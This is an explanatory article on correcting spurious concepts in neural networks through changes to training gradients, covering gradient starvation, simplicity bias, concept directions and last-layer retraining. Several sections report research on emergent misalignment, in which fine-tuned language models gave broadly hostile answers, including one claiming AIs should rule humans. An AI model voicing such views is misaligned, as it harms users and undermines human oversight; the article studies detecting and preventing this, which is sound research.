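# Correcting the concepts a neural network has learned by changing its training gradients

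## What it means for a network to learn the wrong concept

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the labels on a set of examples, regardless of how the network arrives at those outputs. A network can therefore score well by using a property that merely accompanies the right answer in the training data, and then fail on examples where the two no longer occur together. Some methods address this by changing the quantity that training minimises, or the resulting weight updates, so that the network comes to depend on the property its designers intended.

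In *From Hope to Safety* (2023), Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues trained three standard image classifiers to decide whether a person has blonde hair, using part of CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs labelled for attributes such as hair colour. Many dark-haired men in the data wear suits, whereas only 6% of the blonde class shows a collar, and the classifiers learned to treat a collar as evidence against blonde hair. ResNet-18 was right on 96.8% of the clean test images but on only 58.3% of the test images with a collar. EfficientNet-B0's accuracy fell about as far, but VGG-16's fell only from 93.7% to 82.8%, so the effect of the same data varied by architecture. The effect was probably stronger than it would be in CelebA as a whole, because Dreyer and colleagues took a tenth of the images and then added every remaining one with a necktie.

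Language models show a stranger version of the problem. *Fine-tuning* means training an already trained model further, usually on a small and specific dataset. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security holes and did not mention them to the user. The model then wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. In an exchange that opens Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), a researcher asked the model for three philosophical thoughts, and it replied that AIs are superior to humans and should rule the world. Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* for broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

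The rate depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original figures as 20% of answers on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had preregistered. The unmodified GPT-4o never answered this way, according to study co-author Owain Evans, cited in The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. Two control datasets narrow down the cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that neither secure code nor insecure code presented as educational produced the effect. The educational dataset contains nearly the same code as the harmful one, so the difference seems to lie in what the examples imply about the intentions of whoever is answering.

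There is enough evidence to take the effect seriously, but how general it is remains unsettled, and no single rate describes it. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced it at OpenAI. They also obtained it by training on wrong advice about health, law and car maintenance, and with reinforcement learning, where the model receives only a score for each answer. Results on open models are less consistent. Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on both code datasets and counted harmful answers in 1.8 to 5.2% of cases after the insecure version and 4.5 to 8.0% after the educational one, which if anything reverses the original ordering. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight open-weight models, whose susceptibility spans almost the full range of its measure; Qwen3.8-27B showed virtually no shift. Coherence fell in all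 eight, so some of the apparent malice may be general damage to the model. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) goes further and argues that the behaviour is brittle, depends on seemingly minor properties of the training data, and may partly be an artefact of datasets and evaluation choices.

### Concepts, activations and directions

A *concept* is a property of the input or output that people can name and that the network represents internally, such as "collar" or "reckless advice". A *spurious feature* predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about, so predictions based on it fail when the feature and the label no longer occur together. The collar fits this definition exactly. Emergent misalignment fits it more loosely, because the code examples carry no label for the character of their author. Still, the examples are equally compatible with a narrow habit of writing bad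 code and a general readiness to do harm. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model may have absorbed many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning amplifies the malicious ones because they make the insecure answers more probable. On this account, the unwanted concept fits all of the training data, and the problem appears only on other questions.

To act on a concept during training, one must find how the network represents it. The *activation* $a(x)$ is the vector of numbers that a chosen layer produces for one input $x$, and the remaining layers form a function $\tilde f$ that turns it into the output $\tilde f(a(x))$. A *concept direction* $h$ is a direction in the space of activations along which the activations move when the concept is present. One simple way to find $h$ is to subtract the mean activation for inputs without the concept from the mean activation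 for inputs with it. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes "persona vectors", directions for character traits in language models, as differences of this kind.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) lets researchers look for learned concepts without naming them first. It is a second model, trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features, each with its own direction, and people can give many of these features a readable label. Wang and colleagues fitted an SAE with 2.1 million features to a middle layer of GPT-4o and identified ten that most strongly control misaligned behaviour. They named the strongest "toxic persona", because the texts that activate it most are usually toxic speech by morally questionable characters. This name is a human interpretation of those texts and could be wrong or too narrow. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona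 Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) gives it some support, having found similar features in four open-weight models, where misaligned fine-tuning amplified features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation.

### Groups, and why averages hide the fault

A *group label* records both an example's class and whether the spurious feature is present. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) uses the same CelebA hair-colour task but treats gender as the spurious feature, which gives four groups. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists their sizes in the training data: 71,629 women and 66,874 men without blonde hair, 22,880 blonde women, and 1,387 blond men. A classifier that labelled every man as not blond would misclassify about 2% of the men in the training data.

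*Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the group for which the model does worst. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way and measured 94.8% average accuracy on test images but only 41.1% for the worst group. On the training images, even the worst group's accuracy was 99.9%. The network had fitted the rare examples without learning anything from them that carried over to new ones. Such a failure barely affects average accuracy because only 180 of the 19,962 test images show blond men, so misclassifying all of them would lower the average by less than one percentage point.

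Dreyer and colleagues blame the collar and Sagawa and colleagues blame gender, for the same task on the same photographs. Both are correct, because a collar is one of several visible features that go with being a man in these pictures. A person has to name the feature to correct, and the choice matters because a network that no longer responds to collars might still respond to beards.

### Two meanings of "gradient"

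The *loss* $L(\theta)$ is a number that measures how far the outputs of a network with weights $\theta$ fall from the training labels. Training lowers it in small steps. The *training gradient* is the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights, and it sets the next update, here with step size $\eta$:

$$g = \nabla_\theta L(\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, g$$

The *output gradient* is the derivative of the model's output with respect to its input or, as here, its activations:

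$$s(x) = \nabla_a \tilde f(a(x))$$

The gradient of the output with respect to the activation, $s(x)$, measures sensitivity and is not used to update the network. Its inner product with a concept direction, $s(x)\cdot h$, gives the approximate change in the output per unit of movement along that direction. For example, if the output is a score for "blonde", $h$ is the collar direction, and the product is −2, then moving the activation by 0.1 along $h$ lowers the score by about 0.2.

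Papers on correction use "gradient" for both the output gradient and the training gradient, and the two are easy to confuse because a method can use one to control the other. Dreyer and colleagues add the square of $s(x)\cdot h$ to the loss, so that the training gradient changes the weights in a way that shrinks the output gradient along $h$. Other methods remove a component of the training gradient, or block the gradient from reaching certain weights, without computing how sensitive the output is to the concept. These methods constrain the weight updates but do not specify what the finished model will respond to.

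### A missing concept or an unused one

A network can have poor worst-group accuracy for two different reasons. It may lack the intended concept, meaning that nothing in its activations reliably distinguishes blonde hair from dark. Or it may represent hair colour well enough but give it too little weight relative to the collar when it computes the output.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, devised a direct way to tell these apart. They used Waterbirds, a dataset for classifying waterbirds and landbirds that Sagawa and colleagues made by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. In 95% of the training images, the background matches the type of bird. A ResNet-50 trained on these images scored 73.8% on its worst group, but its worst-group accuracy rose to 93.7% when the birds were placed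 on plain grey. When the background matched the bird in every training image, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. A network trained on balanced backgrounds reached 94.7% on grey, so the networks trained on unbalanced backgrounds had learned to recognize birds nearly as well.

In their results, a network trained only on birds against grey, with no spurious backgrounds, scored 75.2% on the worst group of the ordinary test images. This was hardly better than the 73.8% scored by the network trained on misleading backgrounds. Low worst-group accuracy therefore shows that something is wrong, but it cannot by itself establish that the network has learned to rely on the spurious feature.

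These networks had also been pretrained on ImageNet, a large general image collection, which may explain why they represented birds so well. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment without pretraining. They built images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder to classify in the bottom half. The task was to classify the bottom half. When the digit always agreed with the label, a ResNet-20 relied on it completely and got 0% accuracy on the worst group. They then fitted a linear classifier to the network's activations, using data with balanced groups. In two versions of the dataset, with digits or items of clothing in the bottom half, this classifier recovered the harder feature with high accuracy. It did not in the version with photographs of cars and trucks, where the perfect correlation and a large gap in difficulty had left the intended concept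 poorly represented. The network recovered that concept well once the correlation dropped to 99%.

Networks do sometimes fail to learn the intended concept, though this is apparently the less common fault on these benchmarks. Theoretical work also suggests that it can happen. *Freeze then Train* (2022) derives that ordinary training learns the intended features only if they are much less noisy than the spurious ones. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) describes a setting where a simple shortcut keeps a network from learning the intended feature from an amount of data that would otherwise be enough.

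The repair depends on whether the network has already learned the intended concept. If the network has learned the concept but doesn't use it, it may be enough to retrain the last layer on a small balanced dataset, or to penalise reliance on the spurious feature so that the network uses the intended concept instead. If the network hasn't learned the concept, penalising reliance on the collar only removes the one cue that worked. The network then has to form new features, which requires more examples in which collar and hair colour disagree, or a different starting point. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) found that the choice of architecture and pre-training greatly affects how well a network represents the intended features, while specialised training methods for group robustness added little over ordinary training.

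Emergent misalignment looks more like disuse, since GPT-4o gave acceptable answers before the fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues restored such answers with about 120 examples of secure code, which seems too few to teach them from scratch. However, *An Emergent Mirage* reports that the near-instant recovery in its own experiments depended on superficial properties of the data, so this evidence calls for some caution.

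### Where training can be changed

A training step draws examples, passes them forward through the layers, computes the loss, passes derivatives backward to obtain the training gradient, and updates the weights, in that order. A correction can be made at any of these points.

Sagawa and colleagues intervene on the examples, giving more weight to members of whichever group currently does worst by minimising that group's loss. Other methods change the forward pass. Nadaf applies *projection*, which removes a vector's component along a chosen direction or subspace, to the activations throughout fine-tuning. *Preventative steering* instead adds an unwanted direction to the activations during training, so that the weights need not learn it, and removes it afterwards. Dreyer and colleagues add their penalty to the loss, as do Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) in *BLOCK-EM*, whose penalty grows when fine-tuning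 pushes selected SAE features past their level in the original model. Nadaf also tried projection on the training gradient, in the backward pass. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduces a method that masks that gradient differently for different data, usually with ones and zeros, to control which part of the network learns from which examples.

| Place | What changes | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
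| Example weights | Some groups count for more in the loss | A group label for every training example |
| Forward pass during training | Activations lose or gain a chosen direction | A concept direction or subspace |
| Added loss term | Training penalises sensitivity to a concept, or growth in chosen features | A concept direction; or a list of harmful features and a frozen copy of the original model |
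| Backward pass | The training gradient loses a component | A direction or subspace to remove |
| Set of weights updated | Only chosen layers or regions learn from given data | A choice of region, and either labels for the data to confine there or a small balanced dataset |

Some entries in the last column are much harder to obtain than others. Group labels have to cover the whole training set, whereas a concept direction needs only a sample of inputs with and without the concept. Ustaomeroglu and Qu need a copy of the model that has already become misaligned to choose their features, so somebody must already have seen the failure. Editing a finished model, by contrast, leaves training unchanged and alters either the weights afterwards or the activations whenever the model runs. One of the methods that Dreyer and colleagues compare takes this approach, suppressing the collar direction at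 test time.

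## Why training favours spurious features

The loss that remains after each update drives the next one. If a spurious feature is quick to learn and right on most examples, it removes most of the loss within a few updates, and the remaining loss produces too small a gradient to teach the network much else. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) argue in *Gradient Starvation*, named after this effect, that it is a leading cause of networks learning some predictive features and missing others. It is only part of the explanation, because a feature's simplicity also matters and networks often learn the intended feature but give it too little weight.

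### How one feature starves another

Take a task with two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and a network that outputs one score $\hat y$, called a *logit*, whose sign gives the predicted class. The usual loss for one example, and the strength $p$ with which that example pulls on the score, are

$$\ell = \log\left(1+e^{-y\hat y}\right), \qquad p = -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial (y\hat y)} = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,y\hat y}}$$

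The product $y\hat y$ is the example's *margin*. It is positive when the prediction is right and grows with the network's confidence. The pull $p$ is 0.5 at a margin of zero, about 0.01 at a margin of 4.5, and close to 1 for an example that the network gets badly wrong. Each example's contribution to the gradient of every weight is multiplied by $p$. A photograph that the network already classifies confidently from the collar therefore does almost nothing to help it learn hair colour, even though the hair is just as visible.

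Logistic regression, which scores an input by a weighted sum of its features, is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose the core feature, the one the task is about, always equals the label, while the spurious feature has size 3 and a sign that agrees with the label 95% of the time. Both weights start at zero and the learning rate is 1, so each update adds to a weight the average of $p \cdot y \cdot x$ over the data, where $x$ is the value of that weight's feature.

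At the start $p = 0.5$ for every example. The core weight gains $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$ and the spurious weight gains $0.5 \times 3 \times (0.95 - 0.05) = 1.35$. Now the 95% of examples where the features agree have a margin of $0.5 + 3 \times 1.35 = 4.55$ and a pull of only 0.0105. The other 5% have a margin of −3.55 and a pull of 0.972. The second update to the core weight is therefore

$$0.95 \times 0.0105 + 0.05 \times 0.972 \approx 0.06$$

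Some of this decline would happen anyway, since the core feature also reduces the loss. The same calculation with other data separates the two effects:

| Training data | First update to the core weight | Second update |
|---|---|---|
| Core feature alone | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| With a spurious feature that agrees 95% of the time | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| With a spurious feature that always agrees | 0.50 | 0.007 |

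The exceptions are only a twentieth of the data, but they supply over four fifths of that second update of 0.06 and also push the spurious weight down by 0.12. If training continues, this small model classifies the exceptions correctly after about 23 updates. Without exceptions, the two weights would grow in a fixed ratio of 1 to 3 however long training lasted, and the model would misclassify every later example in which the features disagreed.

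Unlike logistic regression on two features, a large network can also memorise the exceptions one by one. This probably explains why the ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained on CelebA did so much better on its worst group in training than in testing. Once the network has memorised the exceptions, their contribution to the gradient disappears too.

Pezeshki and colleagues show the effect in a network with 500 hidden units, trained to separate two crescent-shaped clouds of points. When the clouds overlap slightly along the horizontal axis, the network learns a curved boundary that uses both axes. When the clouds are shifted slightly so that a straight line can separate them, the network ignores the vertical axis almost entirely. Longer training, weight decay (a penalty on the size of the weights), dropout and a different optimiser each failed to restore the curved boundary.

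Their formal definition covers features in a technical sense, as directions that come out of a singular value decomposition of the network's derivatives with respect to its weights. Each feature $j$ has a strength $s_j$, and the trained network has a response $z_j^*$ to it, which measures how far it has learned to use that feature. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{\mathrm{d} z_j^*}{\mathrm{d}(s_i^2)} < 0$$

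Making feature $i$ stronger leaves the network with less of feature $j$ at the end of training. Their theorem states that this happens to the weaker of two features whenever the two share training examples.

Starvation is not always harmful. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that neglecting the weaker features may protect a network from overfitting if the strongest ones also hold in the data it will meet later. They also borrow a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. Learning the arrows does no damage in itself, but a network that has learned them has no loss left from which to learn chess.

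### Spectral decoupling

The remedy that Pezeshki and colleagues propose, *spectral decoupling*, drops the usual penalty on the weights and penalises the squared logits instead:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i \hat y_i}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i \hat y_i^{\,2}$$

A network can lower the loss on an example by growing more confident in a feature it already uses or by learning a new one. The penalty discourages the first option, because greater confidence requires larger logits. In the logistic regression above, with the loss averaged over examples and $\lambda = 0.1$, the best solution under spectral decoupling has a core weight of 1.63 and a spurious weight of zero. An ordinary weight penalty of the same strength gives weights of 0.92 and 0.61, and the model still gets all the exceptions wrong. The spurious weight reaches exactly zero under spectral decoupling because the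 core feature here can give every training example the same margin, which is not true in general. If the spurious feature always agrees with the label, the data contain only one feature in the technical sense, and spectral decoupling does not help. Both weights shrink, but their ratio stays at 1 to 3.

The proof applies to fewer cases than the method. It assumes two classes and a network so wide that its output is approximately linear in its weights. The starvation theorem also assumes two weakly coupled features. The result that the penalty decouples the features holds for any amount of coupling, but only in the same linearised network. The theory gives no way to tell which feature is the intended one, so it can show at most that the penalty spreads learning more evenly across features.

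The experiments with ordinary networks included Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour predicts the label during training but mostly contradicts it at test time. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with spectral decoupling, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on greyscale digits. The network trained with spectral decoupling had still learned colour. On blank images containing only colour, it and the ordinarily trained network both scored 9.4%, but it was far less confident, so a digit's shape could outweigh the colour when a digit was present.

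On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, for a loss of about three points in average accuracy. This is impressive for a method that trains without group labels, but tuning it required outside information. Pezeshki and colleagues state that they chose the Coloured MNIST settings with access to the test environment. For CelebA, they used a variant that pulls the logits towards a target value, and they picked its four settings for the best worst-group performance, which can't be measured without group labels.

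### Simplicity bias

In the worked example, training favours the spurious feature because it is large, but training can also favour a spurious feature because it is simple. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as the feature allows. The simplest features need one piece, a single straight cut between the classes. If the two classes alternate in five bands along an axis, separating them takes four pieces.

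Shah and colleagues built datasets in which one simple feature and many banded ones each predicted the label perfectly, trained several kinds of network on them, and then shuffled features across the test examples. Accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the simple feature but didn't change when they shuffled all the banded ones, even with 249 banded features. Four standard image classifiers behaved the same way on images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. The networks could have learned the harder features, because the same architectures did so when the simple one was missing. Shah and colleagues also proved that gradient descent leads a network with one hidden layer to rely almost entirely on the simple feature, even if the other is equally predictive.

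In their most damaging result, a simple feature predicted the label 95% of the time, while each of the other features, which had seven bands, predicted it every time. The networks still used only the simple feature, and were about 95% accurate on test data but between 98% and nearly 100% accurate on training data, because they had fitted the exceptions without learning the features that predict them. Searching over learning rates, batch sizes and other optimiser settings did not help.

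It is unclear how far this carries over to real data, because the datasets are mostly synthetic. Shah and colleagues hypothesise that spurious features in practice tend to be the simple ones. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) attributes the early reliance on semi-synthetic images to the lack of a general definition of a feature, and gives a rigorous definition for networks with one hidden layer.

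More recent theory drops the linear approximation. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, the label depends on whether two binary inputs differ, so neither input alone predicts it. A third input agrees with the label most of the time, and the rest are noise. The weight on the third input grows exponentially. Most examples then have a large margin, learning slows, and the intended feature stays suppressed, much as in the worked example. With enough data to learn the intended rule if the shortcut were absent, accuracy tends to 100% where the shortcut holds and to zero where it fails. Memorisation cannot explain this, because each update uses fresh examples.

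The theorem applies only when exceptions are so rare that their share of the data shrinks to zero as the number of inputs grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the outcome is milder when this share stays fixed, with the network eventually learning the intended rule in one group of neurons and keeping the shortcut in another.

### Learned but underused

A network of that second kind already contains the features it needs. Kirichenko and colleagues use this in a procedure called *deep feature reweighting*. They train a network in the ordinary way, then replace only its last layer, fitting the new one by logistic regression on a small dataset in which every group is the same size. A penalty favours solutions with few non-zero weights, so that the regression can drop unhelpful features. They average ten fits on different balanced samples.

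The table shows their accuracies in per cent on two image tasks and two language tasks. In MultiNLI, a network predicts whether one sentence contradicts another, and the spurious feature is the presence of negation words. In CivilComments, it detects toxic comments, and the spurious feature is the mention of a group such as women or Muslims.

| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, new last layer | Average, before and after |
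|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 → 94.2 |
| CelebA hair colour | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 → 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 → 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 → 87.2 |

To test whether training the whole network with group labels produces better features, Izmailov and colleagues gave new last layers to networks trained in different ways. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was initially 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with training that minimises the worst group's loss. With new last layers, it was 91.1% and 90%. Across all their datasets, the advantage of any specialised method over ordinary training shrank to at most one or two points. Most of the benefit of those methods therefore seems to come from how the last layer weights the features.

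This seems to conflict with gradient starvation, which predicts that the network barely learns the intended feature. Exceptions to the spurious correlation, which real datasets usually contain, largely reconcile the two. In the car-and-truck images of Kirichenko and colleagues, exceptions in 1% of the training data were enough for the network to represent the vehicles well. A few exceptions can evidently maintain enough gradient for a network to learn a feature, even if it still relies more on another.

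Retraining the last layer fails or falls short when the earlier layers do not carry enough of the intended feature. The clearest case is when the spurious and intended features are perfectly correlated and the spurious one is much easier to learn. A less artificial case is that ImageNet classifiers tend to recognise objects by texture. On images where shape and texture conflict, a standard ResNet-50 followed the shape 21.4% of the time. Fitting a new last layer to images without reliable texture raised this to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on those images gave 81.4% but somewhat reduced accuracy on ordinary images. On a satellite-image task, Izmailov and colleagues reached only 50% accuracy for the worst region by retraining the last layer, though this was the best published result at the time.

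*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) examined last-layer retraining on medical data and concluded that it can improve the worst group's accuracy but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations. This is not very surprising, because a new last layer reweights the old features and removes none of them. The procedure also assumes that ordinary training learns both the spurious and the intended feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar observe that this assumption still lacks theoretical justification, and under their most extreme conditions the network does not learn the intended feature.

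### Broad and narrow solutions in language models

A related puzzle is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on bad financial advice becomes broadly misaligned, though it could have learned only to give bad financial advice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) argues that training tends to find the broader solution because it is easier. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) summarises the case that different harmful fine-tunings converge on a shared direction for general misalignment, and that this broad solution is more stable, reaches a lower loss, and has more influence in the pretraining distribution.

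The argument resembles simplicity bias, because the narrow solution has to combine harm with a condition on the subject, whereas the broad one needs no condition. The dataset also resembles the worked example without exceptions, because every training answer is bad and nothing in the data penalises a model for becoming worse on other subjects.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) searched for the narrow solution by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, including cyclic ones that might move training to a different solution. They looked for a run that behaved better on general questions while fitting the training data at least as well. They found no meaningful case, and the apparent differences shrank as they asked more evaluation questions. This supports the claim that narrow solutions are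 hard to reach, but only weakly, because they varied just the schedule and tested one model on one dataset.

Reddy and colleagues took models already misaligned by insecure code and compared the training gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples with the gradients of the models' own harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. A randomly chosen insecure example matched the harmful answers more closely than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model, but only 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model, where chance is 50%. Training on insecure code and training on general malice therefore seem to change some of the same weights. However, the gradients were measured after fine-tuning, so they cannot show that the overlap existed at the start and steered training towards the broad solution.

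Other findings fit the argument less well. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions, and even the most upvoted answers produced some broad misalignment, although the most downvoted produced more. A model can fit good answers without learning any harmful solution, broad or narrow, so part of the effect may be *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training overwrites earlier training, in this case in safe behaviour. The stability of the broad solution is also uncertain. In *An Emergent Mirage*, the near-instant recovery from misalignment depended largely on the length of the responses. With lengths evened out, the models could switch repeatedly between misaligned and aligned behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* treats the cause of the broad generalisation as an open question, because differences in training setup, among other things, prevent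 a direct test of the rival explanations.

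## Finding the unwanted concept inside the model

People can understand why training favours spurious features without knowing where a particular network represents one. To correct the network, they need something specific to act on: a concept direction, a set of SAE features, or a list of the training examples that the fault affects. If they already know that the collar is the problem, they can start from labelled photographs. Finding a feature that nobody suspected is harder, and there is less evidence for the methods for doing so.

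### A direction from labelled examples

A *concept activation vector* (CAV) is a concept direction estimated from two sets of inputs, one with the concept and one without. Researchers usually run both sets through the network up to a chosen layer, train a linear classifier to tell their activations apart, and use the classifier's weights as the direction. Most use a support vector machine (SVM), though ridge, lasso and logistic regression also work. Each image needs only a yes-or-no label, and nobody has to mark where the concept appears, so the method also works for concepts that have no location, such as brightness.

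Unfortunately, the direction that best separates two sets is not always the direction in which the concept moves the activations. Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is the concept $t$, which is 1 when present and 0 when absent, plus some noise $e$. The second is the same noise:

$$a_1 = t + e, \qquad a_2 = e$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives exactly $t$, so a classifier with weights $(1,-1)$ separates the sets perfectly. But adding the concept to an input raises $a_1$ by 1 and leaves $a_2$ alone, so the true direction is $(1,0)$. The cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, is

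$$\frac{(1,-1)\cdot(1,0)}{\sqrt{2}\times 1} \approx 0.71$$

The classifier gives weight to $a_2$ because $a_2$ cancels the noise, even though it contains no information about the concept. The noise need not be random. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) counts as noise any signal unrelated to the concept label, including the signals of other concepts.

The alternative is to measure how each activation varies with the label. For labelled examples $(x,t)$, with mean activation $\bar a$ and mean label $\bar t$, the *signal-CAV* is

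$$h = \sum_{x,t}\,(a(x)-\bar a)(t-\bar t)$$

This is the covariance of the activations with the concept label, up to a scale factor. In the example, if the noise is independent of the concept, only $a_1$ varies with $t$, so the result points along $(1,0)$. With yes-or-no labels, the formula gives a multiple of the difference between the mean activations of the two classes.

The choice of direction affects whether the correction works. If the rest of the network outputs $a_1 + a_2$, adding the concept raises the output by 1. The output gradient is $(1,1)$, and its inner product with the classifier's direction $(1,-1)$ is zero, so a penalty on that product would not reduce the network's dependence on the concept. The gradient's inner product with $(1,0)$ is 1, so a penalty on this product would act on that dependence.

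The covariance fails differently, by mixing in other features that tend to occur with the concept. If $e$ is half a unit higher on average when the concept is present, the direction becomes $(1.5, 0.5)$. A collar direction from CelebA therefore probably contains some of what distinguishes men from women in the photographs. Dreyer and colleagues computed each CAV within a single class, here blonde people with and without collars, which at least keeps hair colour roughly constant.

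To measure how well CAVs match the true direction, Dreyer and colleagues needed concepts that they could add to an image at will. They put a timestamp on ImageNet photographs, brightened X-rays of children's hands, and hid a message in the least significant bits of skin-lesion images. For each image they recorded the change in activations, $\Delta a$, and then compared the CAV with the average change:

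$$\bar s = \frac{h\cdot\overline{\Delta a}}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert\overline{\Delta a}\rVert}$$

On VGG-16, this alignment was over 90% for signal-CAVs and under 60% for CAVs from the SVM and the regressions. ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 showed a similar pattern. Alignment with the change in individual images was lower, partly because some images, such as a dark photograph with a black timestamp, barely changed.

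Pahde and colleagues compared signal-CAVs with SVM directions at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, using three datasets with controlled concepts. The SVM was better at separating images with and without the concept, but the signal-CAV was closer to the true direction at every layer. They also found that classifiers are sensitive to the scale of the activations. An activation with large values needs only a small weight, so the weight vector turns away from it. Normalising the activations first improved the classifiers' directions, but the signal-CAVs were still closer to the true direction.

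These experiments probably make the covariance look better than it would with features that occur naturally in photographs. The formula needs the concept to be independent of the rest of the image, which is nearly true of an inserted timestamp but not of a real collar, which appears with a suit and often a beard. Dreyer and colleagues used the last convolutional layer and describe the choice of layer as an open question.

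### Contrasting prompts over identical text

With a language model, people can describe a concept such as "reckless advice" in a prompt instead of collecting labelled examples. The simplest methods find a direction for the concept by subtracting the model's activations for one prompt from those for its opposite. *Contrastive activation addition* averages this difference over many pairs of prompts, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) adopts it as the simpler and better supported choice. Averaging removes accidental differences between the prompts but not systematic ones. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) points out that the two sets of prompts often also differ in length, syntax and answer format, so the direction may encode those differences instead of the concept.

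Holding the text fixed avoids much of this. Take a set of written responses $r_1,\dots,r_N$ and run each through the model twice, once after an instruction $p^+$ to give reckless advice and once after an instruction $p^-$ to give careful advice. Average the activations over the tokens of the response, which are words or pieces of words, and subtract:

$$h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\bar a(r_i \mid p^+) - \bar a(r_i \mid p^-)\Big]$$

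The same words appear on both sides, so the effects of their length, vocabulary and format cancel, leaving the instruction's effect on how the model represents those words. The remaining difference could still reflect how the instructions are phrased, which is a reason to use several differently worded pairs. It might also represent being told to be reckless more than being reckless, and fine-tuning on bad advice involves no such instruction.

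Other methods keep less of the text constant. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026), which deals with personal writing styles, runs a fixed answer through the model for the positive side but has the model write a new one for the negative side. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) asks the model the same question twice, once with an aligned instruction and once with a malicious one, and has it write both responses. The activations then come from answers the model would give, but the texts being compared are different. This method also finds the direction by logistic regression, so it may have the classifier problem from the worked example. When the texts differ, *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) pairs each token's activation with the most similar one from the other set before subtracting, which should remove some of the difference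 in content.

### Choosing SAE features

Contrasting prompts require someone to name the concept in advance. Ustaomeroglu and Qu instead start from a model that has already become misaligned and search for the features responsible. Their main experiment uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and an SAE with about 131,000 features, fitted to the output of the 20th of the model's 32 layers. The search relies on *steering*, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs, without changing any weights. It has three stages:

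1. Run the original and the misaligned model on 44 prompts that tend to elicit harmful behaviour, and compute how much each feature's average activation differs between them. Keep the 250 features that rose most and the 250 that fell most.
2. Steer the original model along each feature in the direction that fine-tuning moved it, and see whether harmful answers become more common. Steer the misaligned model the opposite way and see whether they become less common. Add the two effects, then keep the best 40 features that rose and the best 40 that fell.
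3. Try a range of steering strengths for each remaining feature, and find the strongest at which no more than 10% of answers are incoherent. Rank the features by their effects at that strength and keep 20.

The score in the second and third stages rewards a feature that can both cause and repair the behaviour. If $M$ is the share of harmful answers, and $\alpha_{\text{ind}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{rep}}$ are the steering strengths for inducing and repairing it, then

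$$\text{score} = \big[M_{\text{orig}}(\alpha_{\text{ind}}) - M_{\text{orig}}(0)\big] + \big[M_{\text{mis}}(0) - M_{\text{mis}}(\alpha_{\text{rep}})\big]$$

For instance, a feature that raises harmful answers from 0% to 30% in the original model and cuts them from 40% to 15% in the misaligned one scores 55 points (30 + 25).

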